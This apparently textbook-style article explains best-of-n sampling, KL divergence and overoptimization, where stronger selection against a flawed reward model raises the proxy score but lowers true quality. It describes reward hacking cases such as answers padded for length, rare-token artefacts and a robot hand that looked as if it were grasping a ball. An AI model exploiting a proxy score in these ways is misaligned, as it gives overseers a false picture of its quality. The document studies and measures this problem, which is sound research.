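# How hard to optimize against an imperfect reward at inference time

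## Proxy scores, true quality and the strength of optimization

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n different answers to the same question, say 100, and a second program scores them. The user sees only the answer with the highest score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to spend extra computation on a query. Similar methods steer image generators and robots.

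The user wants the most correct or most helpful of the 100 answers, but for most questions no program can measure that directly, so the score is an approximation. Using it to choose among a handful of answers often gives a better result than taking a single answer, but choosing among thousands can give a worse result than choosing among a handful, even though the winning score is higher.

### How a reward model gets its scores

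The scoring program is usually a reward model. Engineers build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing the output layer that predicts the next word, and attaching a small component that turns a question and an answer into one number. The number should track human judgement, so they train the model on human judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore compare pairs of answers. In the survey's running example, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

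A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links such choices to scores. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\ln P$ over the pairs, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. The penalty for a pair is 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by three points and 3.05 when it trails by three, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

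The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 4 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift each reward model's scores so that the unoptimized language model averages zero, which lets them plot several reward models on one graph.

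A comparison also doesn't record why an answer was preferred. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label shows only that it won. Comparing many pairs makes it partly possible to tell these reasons apart. But according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if a large share of the preferred answers are detailed or polite, a model trained on such comparisons may give more weight to detail and politeness everywhere, including on questions where neither matters.

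Mistakes like these do the most damage on unusual outputs. Annotators mostly compare the kinds of answers that language models ordinarily write, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores anything else. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better within the training data, a reward model fitted to those data will keep scoring longer answers higher, because no pair in the data shows where the benefit stops. In related experiments, they had seen optimized models produce very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Lambert mentions a stranger artefact, in which repeating certain rare tokens (words or fragments of words) happens to raise the score.

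Drawing more samples makes such outputs more likely to appear. If a language model writes a particular odd answer once in 200 attempts, a pool of five answers contains it about 2.5% of the time, and a pool of 500 about 92%. If its score is inflated enough, best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that best-of-n fails because the score is a reasonable guide to typical answers, but a larger n selects more atypical ones whose high scores rest on spurious correlations.

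### Proxy reward, true reward and the peak

The *proxy reward* is the computable score that a procedure uses to choose or steer outputs. It usually comes from a reward model, but it can also come from a physics simulator or a set of software tests. The *true reward*, or true quality, is what the score should measure, such as correctness or human preference. The *reference model* is the unmodified model that produces the outputs before any selection or steering. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours outputs with a high proxy reward over the reference model's typical outputs.

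*Overoptimization* is the regime in which more optimization pressure raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Many papers call it reward hacking. The *peak* is the setting with the highest expected true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the hacking threshold. Under its definition, hacking occurs when the expected true reward falls past some setting while the expected proxy reward keeps rising, so a single bad pick does not count. If the proxy conflicts with true quality from the start, the best setting is no pressure.

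Yu and colleagues measured one such fall with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples per problem. True reward is easy to measure there because each answer is either right or wrong. For open-ended requests, measuring it takes many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They acknowledge that this doesn't capture a further gap between what labellers mark as better and what people intend. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

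Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that overfits does better on its training examples and worse on fresh examples of the same task. Under overoptimization, the proxy reward improves even on fresh questions, but it is not quite the right measure of quality. Detecting the problem requires some other measure of quality, because scoring more test questions with the same reward model will not expose it.

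Economists noticed the general pattern first. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The law is not quantitative, but choosing how hard to optimize depends mainly on how much targeting a given measure can take before it fails, which has to be determined empirically.

### The winner's curse

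Part of the problem arises even with ordinary outputs. Suppose every score equals the answer's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The highest of 100 scores will tend to overstate its answer's quality, because an answer reaches the top partly through merit and partly through a lucky error. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. Bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest estimate wins, and the winner tends to overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects figures on this effect. In classroom auctions of a jar worth 8.00 dollars, the mean winning bid was 10.01 dollars. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the profit that theory predicted. At the 1969 lease sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled 900 million dollars and the second-highest bids 370 million. The jar auctions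 are clearer evidence of overpayment because the experimenters knew the jar's value.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, overestimate its value, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their example (reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 100 such options, it would average about 2.5.

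Choosing loses nothing in that example, since every option has a true value of zero. The winner's estimate climbs, but its true value doesn't change, so the winner's curse by itself leads to overestimates without lowering quality. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments that compare several options, likewise treats the winner's curse and regret (the loss from picking the wrong option) as separate targets. In best-of-n, the top score overestimates the returned answer's quality, and does so more as n grows. Whether quality also falls depends on how the errors behave among the highest-scoring outputs. Khalaf and colleagues use "winner's curse" more loosely, for the whole rise and fall in quality.

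### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

Pressure needs a unit, and the usual one is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. It measures how far the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from the reference model's distribution. For each possible output, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before. Then average those logarithms over the outputs that the procedure actually returns:

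$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P is the distribution after selection and Q is the reference model's. The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when P and Q are identical.

Suppose a reference model gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, and selection with a reward model that overrates length brings the split to 50–50. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. If stronger selection makes 90% of the answers long, the divergence rises to 1.76 nats. At 100% it reaches its maximum of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, because no short answers are left to replace. The maximum is higher for rarer outputs, and always returning a one-in-100 output gives a divergence of 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, a short formula gives the divergence from n alone, which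 is about 3.6 nats for the best of 100.

KL divergence is not a true distance, though researchers often say "KL distance", because swapping P and Q changes the answer (the 50–50 case gives 0.37 nats in the other direction). It also counts every change in the outputs, including those that may gain nothing in either reward, such as a switch from British to American spelling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model against the score, uses far more KL than best-of-n for both the improvement and the later decline. They conclude that KL works well for comparing settings of one method but should not be used to compare different methods.

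### Computation, pressure and quality gained

The compute a procedure uses, how hard it optimizes and how much the output improves are different things, though talk of "more inference-time compute" tends to conflate them. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in a robot experiment in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They kept a robot's control model fixed and had it propose several candidate movements at each planning step. A simulator scored the candidates for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the top one. The simulator was accurate in some runs, but in others it had deliberate faults, such as noise of about ten centimetres in object positions or an arm that responded too strongly to commands.

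Across 60 test cases, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% with the accurate simulator and to 47.0% with the faulty ones. Safety violations fell from 10.3% of runs to 4.5% with the accurate simulator, but only to 9.1% with the faulty ones. The accurate and faulty simulators were compared using the same number of candidates, and so roughly the same computation. On one task, placing a frying pan, safe completion reached 100% with the accurate simulator and stayed near zero with noisy object positions, though each figure comes from ten runs.

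Optimization pressure can also change independently of the amount of computation. Khattar and colleagues kept the 75 candidates but, instead of always taking the top score, drew one at random, favouring higher scores to an adjustable degree. At zero, the draw ignores the scores, so the robot behaves as if it had proposed a single movement, even though it generated 75. When the simulated arm over-responded, a moderate degree gave 52.2% safe completions, against 47.8% for always taking the top score. Each figure comes from 600 runs and has a margin of error of around three points, so the difference is suggestive at best. Pressure can also increase without additional computation, as when the multiplier on a steering term is doubled.

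### Choosing the setting at inference time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chat models on preferences, optimizes against the same kind of reward model and carries the same risk. But it changes the model's weights, so every later user gets the same strength of optimization, and adjusting it takes another training run or at least another saved version of the model. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can use 4 samples for one request and 64 for the next, or turn selection off for a kind of question on which the reward model is unreliable. However, best-of-n has to repeat its computation for every request.

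Inference-time selection is also easier to study because the rejected candidates remain available. After scoring 100 answers, a researcher can look at only the first ten to see what best-of-10 would have returned. Khattar and colleagues reused saved batches of 75 candidates this way, and Gao and colleagues estimated results for every smaller n from one large batch. One set of samples can produce a whole curve of quality against n, if the samples' true scores are known.

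The number of samples is the simplest setting of this kind. Procedures that choose randomly among scored candidates have a selection temperature, and those that accept or reject outputs one at a time have a rejection threshold. Search over partial answers has a beam width and a search depth. Methods that steer every step of generation, used mainly in image models, have a guidance scale.

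## How repeated sampling and selection set the pressure

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change which answer it returns. Its behaviour is therefore easiest to describe with the *proxy percentile*, u. This is the rank, from 0 to 1, of an output's proxy reward among the reference model's outputs for the same prompt. An output at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of those outputs.

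### Best-of-n

A single draw from the reference model is equally likely to land anywhere between percentile 0 and percentile 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the chosen output's percentile:

$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

For n = 1 the density is flat. For n = 4 it is $4u^3$, which is close to zero at the bottom of the range and reaches 4 at the top. An output at the top becomes n times as likely, the largest increase any output can get.

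The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, taken over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The reference density is 1 everywhere, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last integral equals −1/n, by integration by parts. Working with percentiles instead of whole outputs loses nothing, because best-of-n selects outputs only by score.

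| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile of the pick | Chance that the pick is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | over 99.9% |

Pressure grows only with the logarithm of computation. Beyond the first few samples, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, whether from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. Reaching a divergence of D nats takes about $e^{D+1}$ samples. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 samples per prompt, 60 times as many as their earlier runs, and raised the divergence from about 6 nats to about 10. Small cuts in n also relieve little excess pressure, since going from 64 samples to 48 removes less than 0.3 nats.

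The best-of-n pick's average percentile is n/(n+1), because that is the probability that it beats one more draw from the reference model. The extra draw is the best of the n+1 with probability 1/(n+1), and otherwise the best-of-n pick beats it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate is at most n/(n+1), and that best-of-n reaches this limit when there are no ties.

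The KL formula also assumes that no two draws get the same score, which means the model can never write the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers state it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n.

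The formula is accurate as long as n times the probability of the chosen answer is much less than one. That usually holds for long, open-ended answers, but not for short factual ones. When Google's Gemma 9B model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula's result was already well above the true value at about 20 samples. An operator who can read off the probability ε that the model gave to the chosen answer can average $\ln\left[(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n)/\varepsilon\right]$ over many picks to get a bound that levels off when the true divergence does.

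Rare answers can also make the divergence rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with five possible answers, where the highest-scoring answer has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence levels off early, then rises again as n approaches 10,000 and best-of-n begins to find that answer. If the answer's high score were a mistake, tests with n up to 1,000 would mostly miss it.

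### The tilted distribution

Best-of-n changes the reference distribution in one particular way. To judge how efficiently it does so, researchers compare it with the *tilted distribution*, which multiplies the probability of each output y by an exponential of its proxy reward r(y) and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{\lambda r(y')}$$

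Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and λ sets the optimization pressure. At λ = 0, the output probabilities are the same as the reference model's. At λ = 1, if one output scores two points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. As λ increases further, all the probability moves toward the highest-scoring output.

The tilted distribution maximizes the average proxy reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence, so no other distribution with the same divergence has a higher average proxy reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the same distribution. But this distribution is optimal only for the proxy. If the proxy overrates some outputs, the tilted distribution favours them as efficiently as it favours good ones.

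Sampling directly from the tilted distribution is impractical because Z(λ) is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token outputs. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reviews several methods that approximate the distribution using only independent samples and their scores, including soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson.

### Soft best-of-n

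Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and scores them, as best-of-n does, but then picks one at random, with higher scores more likely. Candidate i has probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

This is the softmax function, and λ is the *inverse temperature*. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ goes to infinity the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Khattar and colleagues used this adjustable draw to choose among 75 robot movements in their experiment. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method but uses λ for the temperature itself. The temperature divides the reward, so a larger λ in that paper means less pressure.

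Unlike best-of-n, this method depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the inverse temperature λ, so a value chosen for one reward model does not carry over to another unless both score on the same scale. Converting scores to percentiles puts them on a common scale but requires a set of scored samples for each prompt.

With λ fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the gap is at most δ nats if

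$$\lambda \le \ln(1 + 4n\delta)$$

For a gap of 0.1 nats, this allows λ up to 3.3 with 64 samples and up to 6.0 with 1,000. A higher λ could concentrate probability on outputs so rare that the pool probably doesn't contain them, and the softmax can only choose from the pool.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the pressure from the other side. With scores between 0 and 1, the pick's weight is at most $e^{\lambda}$ and each rival's weight is at least 1, so soft best-of-n cannot multiply any output's probability by more than $n/(1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda})$. The divergence therefore satisfies

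$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda}}$$

For a fixed λ, the right-hand side never exceeds λ, however many samples the operator draws. Extra samples here mostly bring the result closer to a fixed target, whereas in ordinary best-of-n they keep adding pressure. The bound is loose. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution at λ = 2 has a divergence of 0.15 nats, far below the limit of 2.

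### What smoothing does when the score is wrong

Aminian and colleagues also ask when the softer choice gives better answers. They measure *regret*, the expected true reward of always returning a truly best answer minus the expected true reward of what the method returns. Both rewards are percentiles, so regret is at most 1. Their upper bound for soft best-of-n has three terms:

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\right) + \sqrt{2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{C_{\text{proxy}}-1}{n}\right)} + \frac{\ln C_{\text{true}}}{\lambda}$$

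Here $C_{\text{true}}$ is one divided by the probability that the reference model assigns to the answers with the highest true reward, and $C_{\text{proxy}}$ is the same quantity for the answers with the highest proxy reward. Large values mean poor coverage. The quantity $\varepsilon_\lambda$ measures the proxy's error. For λ near zero, it is the mean squared error over the reference model's outputs. As λ grows, it gives more weight to the largest errors, until only the worst one counts.

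Raising λ shrinks the last term, which is the loss from not always taking the top score, but increases the first. Ordinary best-of-n removes the last term entirely, but its first term depends on the worst error on any output. If the proxy is perfect, the first term is zero and the bound is smallest for best-of-n. If a few outputs have very large errors and most have small ones, an intermediate λ can give a smaller bound.

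This compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the method with the lower bound does better. The bounds are also often too large to be informative. If the highest-scoring answers have a total probability of one in a million, $\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}}$ is 1,000, and any root error above 0.001 makes the bound exceed 1. For best-of-n, the bound only falls as n grows, so it cannot by itself explain why more samples would make answers worse.

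Aminian and colleagues generated up to 256 answers per prompt with the small language model Olmo-2 1B, using prompts from Attaq, a dataset for finding safety weaknesses. They selected answers with either a strong or a weak reward model, and used another language model's judgement of harmlessness as the true reward. With the weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and smoothing the selection with a moderate inverse temperature reduced the loss. But scores with the weak model stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, while scores with the strong model ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. Smoothing limited the harm from the weak model, but the gain from the strong model was many times larger. The useful inverse temperature depends on the reward model's errors, so the operator has to choose it from data.

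### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adds one so that there is always a candidate. It then generates that many outputs, μ + 1 on average, and returns the one with the highest score.

The chosen output lies below percentile u if the one guaranteed draw does and all the extra draws do. Averaging over the random count gives a probability of $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, and differentiating gives the density

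$$q_\mu(u) = (1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the densities of best-of-Poisson and the tilted distribution both grow exponentially in the score u, so the two distributions nearly coincide. When Khalaf and colleagues matched them to have the same average proxy reward, best-of-Poisson's divergence was at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted distribution's. This is partly because best-of-Poisson sometimes draws a pool of only one or two outputs, so it can still return low-percentile outputs, which ordinary best-of-n almost never does.

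Best-of-n is nearly as efficient as the tilted distribution by this measure. On evenly spread scores, best-of-4 uses 0.636 nats, and the tilted distribution reaches the same average percentile with 0.617. The gap can be wider when there are only a few possible answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers of probability 75%, 20% and 5%, in which best-of-n was less efficient than the tilted distribution until n reached about 50. Best-of-Poisson has a more practical advantage, since μ can be any positive number. Going from one sample to two in best-of-n adds 0.19 nats at once, while a small μ can set any pressure in between.

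The method matches the tilted distribution when the tilt uses scores converted to percentiles. It does not in general approximate a tilt by the raw score, because it uses only the order of the scores and so treats an output that wins by a tiny margin the same as one that wins by ten points.

### Rejection sampling

All these methods draw a pool of outputs and then choose from it, whereas rejection sampling considers outputs one at a time and stops at the first one it accepts. The name is confusing because many language model papers also use it for best-of-n, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*.

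The simplest version has a threshold. The model keeps writing answers until one scores at least Φ. If a share w of the reference model's outputs meet the threshold, the average number of draws is 1/w. Each acceptable output becomes 1/w times as likely and every other output becomes impossible, so the divergence is exactly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula for any yes-or-no filter, without an assumption about ties. The value of w depends on the prompt. The same threshold may accept one answer in three on an easy question (1.1 nats) but only one in 1,000 on a hard one (6.9 nats). A fixed threshold therefore applies the most pressure, and uses the most computation, where the model rarely produces a high-scoring answer. With a fixed n, pressure and computation are much more uniform across prompts.

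Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n achieves a higher proxy win rate than the threshold for a given divergence, but the threshold raises the proxy reward more for a given amount of computation. Accepting only the top 1/64 of outputs takes 64 draws on average, and the accepted output's average percentile is 99.2, compared with 98.5 for best-of-64. But the threshold's divergence is 4.16 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64. Loosening the threshold until its divergence is also 3.17 nats reduces the average number of draws to about 24 and the average percentile to 97.9.

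Instead of using a threshold, a weighted version accepts an output of score r with probability $e^{\lambda(r - r_{\max})}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. An output with the highest score always passes, and one that scores a point less passes with probability $e^{-\lambda}$. The accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. Liu and colleagues, who use this method to collect training examples, say the temperature, $1/\lambda$, reflects how much one trusts the reward model. The more accurate the reward model, the more strictly an operator can reject. Because they don't know $r_{\max}$, they estimate the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled answers.

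Exact rejection sampling can take many draws. If nearly all of a model's outputs score about ten points below the maximum, then at λ = 1 each passes with probability $e^{-10}$, and acceptance takes up to about 22,000 draws. Doubling λ squares this number, so at λ = 2 acceptance takes up to about 485 million draws. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives a bound of this exponential form for models that generate in steps, and concludes that rejection sampling is computationally infeasible under strong tilting. Long outputs increase the number of draws further. The largest ratio between target and reference probabilities determines this number, and according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), that ratio often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

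The number of samples best-of-n needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence, and better algorithms cannot avoid this in general. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) studies any rule that picks one of n samples to imitate a target distribution. If the ratio between the target and sampling distributions has no upper limit, exact imitation can be impossible. If an error of η in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is acceptable, about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\eta}$ samples are enough, and some targets need nearly that many. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that fewer samples are needed for a related task, estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. About $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient for this task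 under fairly general conditions.

In practice, operators accept an approximation. *Q-Probe* (2024) describes soft best-of-n as rejection sampling with a fixed number of draws, which makes the running time predictable and lets the draws run in parallel. Operators can also cap the acceptance ratio below the value exact sampling needs, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) builds a more cautious selection rule on that idea.

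### One example with four answers

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, A, B, C and D, and writes each 25% of the time. Their proxy scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Best-of-4 returns D if at least one of the four draws is D, which has probability $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68.4%. It returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 1/256. The divergence is 0.59 nats, slightly below the formula's 0.64, because the four draws often include repeats.

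In soft best-of-4 at λ = 1, the answers in a pool with one copy of each have weights of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so D has a 64% chance of being selected. But 32% of pools contain no D. Averaged over all pools, D's chance is 50.5%.

Best-of-Poisson with μ = 3 also uses four draws on average. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 2 accepts C and D and takes two draws on average. The weighted version at λ = 1 accepts A, B, C and D with probabilities of 5%, 14%, 37% and 100%, and takes 2.6 draws on average.

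| Method | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL (nats) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.4% | 68.4% | 2.62 | 0.59 | 4 |
| Soft best-of-4, λ = 1 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 29.3% | 50.5% | 2.24 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3 | 2.6% | 8.5% | 24.3% | 64.6% | 2.51 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Rejection, score at least 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 0.69 | 2 |
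| Weighted rejection, λ = 1 (exactly tilted) | 3.2% | 8.7% | 23.7% | 64.4% | 2.49 | 0.44 | 2.6 |

Exact sampling takes little compute here only because one draw in four is the top answer and that answer's score is known in advance, and neither condition holds when a language model writes a paragraph.

Suppose the score of D is a mistake, and the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 0. The average true reward is then 0.75 under the reference model, 0.56 under the tilted distribution and 1.00 under the threshold. The tilted distribution and the threshold both have an average proxy score of about 2.5, and the threshold has the larger divergence. The threshold still does better because it returns C twice as often as the tilted distribution does. With other errors, the order could reverse.

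### Limits of KL divergence as a common scale

Methods differ much more when one of them is reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the reference model, while each reinforcement learning update starts from the model that the previous update produced. KL divergence grows roughly with ln n in best-of-n and, without a KL penalty, approximately with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning. A limit of 6 nats would allow best-of-n about 1,000 samples, but might stop reinforcement learning long before its peak.

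A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because, as Gao and colleagues note, a small but well-targeted change to a model can alter its behaviour substantially. When they compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n by proxy reward instead of KL, the curves looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

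Pressure in best-of-n grows slowly only when the divergence is measured in the usual direction, which averages over the outputs that best-of-n returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − ln n for the other direction, which averages over the reference model's outputs, if there are no ties. At n = 64 that is 58.8 nats instead of 3.17, because best-of-64 makes most of the model's ordinary answers extremely unlikely.

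## How true quality changes as more samples are drawn

The KL formula for best-of-n depends only on n, so it gives the same measure of optimization pressure for an excellent reward model and a useless one. Researchers test whether the chosen answers are better by drawing large pools of answers whose true reward they can check, then plotting the chosen answer's true reward against n.

### An early fall on school arithmetic

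*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the arithmetic dataset that many later studies use. It has about 8,500 problems of two to eight steps, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. The team fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final number was right. They then trained a second model, the *verifier*, to predict how likely a solution is to be correct.

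On the test problems, Cobbe and colleagues used best-of-n with the verifier's probability as the proxy reward. Drawing 100 solutions per problem improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem (5.0 nats) and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a larger search is eventually outweighed by the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They usually used 100 solutions (3.6 nats), which gave most of the benefit with a quarter of the compute.

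Accuracy fell because the verifier gave its highest scores to solutions with wrong final numbers. The training labels also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right number through faulty reasoning, but the test used the same rule, so this flaw alone can't explain the fall.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve and how it changes with the reward model, using open-ended instructions as prompts. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

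In the main experiment, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote many answers to each prompt. Each proxy selected one, and the gold model scored it. The gold reward first rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that a short formula fits the gold reward R well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Quality is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with zero at the language model's average answer. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the rise slows and reverses. Each proxy has its own α and β.

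The peak is where the slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. That gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β. This is twice the value of d at the peak, so the KL divergence is four times as large.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples.

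| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The curve is flat near the top. Any n from 17 to about 2,700 gives at least 90% of the best possible gain, so an operator who misses the peak by a factor of eight loses little quality, though too large an n wastes a lot of computation. Under the same formula, halving β would double the peak's height and move it to 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Nobody draws that many, so quality would only rise in any realistic test.

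Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted better than others they tried, not because a theory implied it. It can't hold everywhere, since under it quality can fall without limit, whereas accuracy on a test cannot go below zero. But they settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and the gold reward in their later run with 60,000 samples still followed the predicted curve.

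The proxy reward was harder to fit. It looks roughly proportional to d, but a straight line fitted the data poorly, and extrapolated fits were too low. This is awkward for operators, who can usually see only the proxy reward.

### What moved the curve

With the language model and the amount of data held fixed, larger proxies had a smaller β, so true quality held up better under stronger optimization. Both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because their accuracy at comparing pairs of answers was close to chance.

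Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though the trends in α and β were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data instead of once made no difference, but training once on four times as much data gave a substantially better proxy. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

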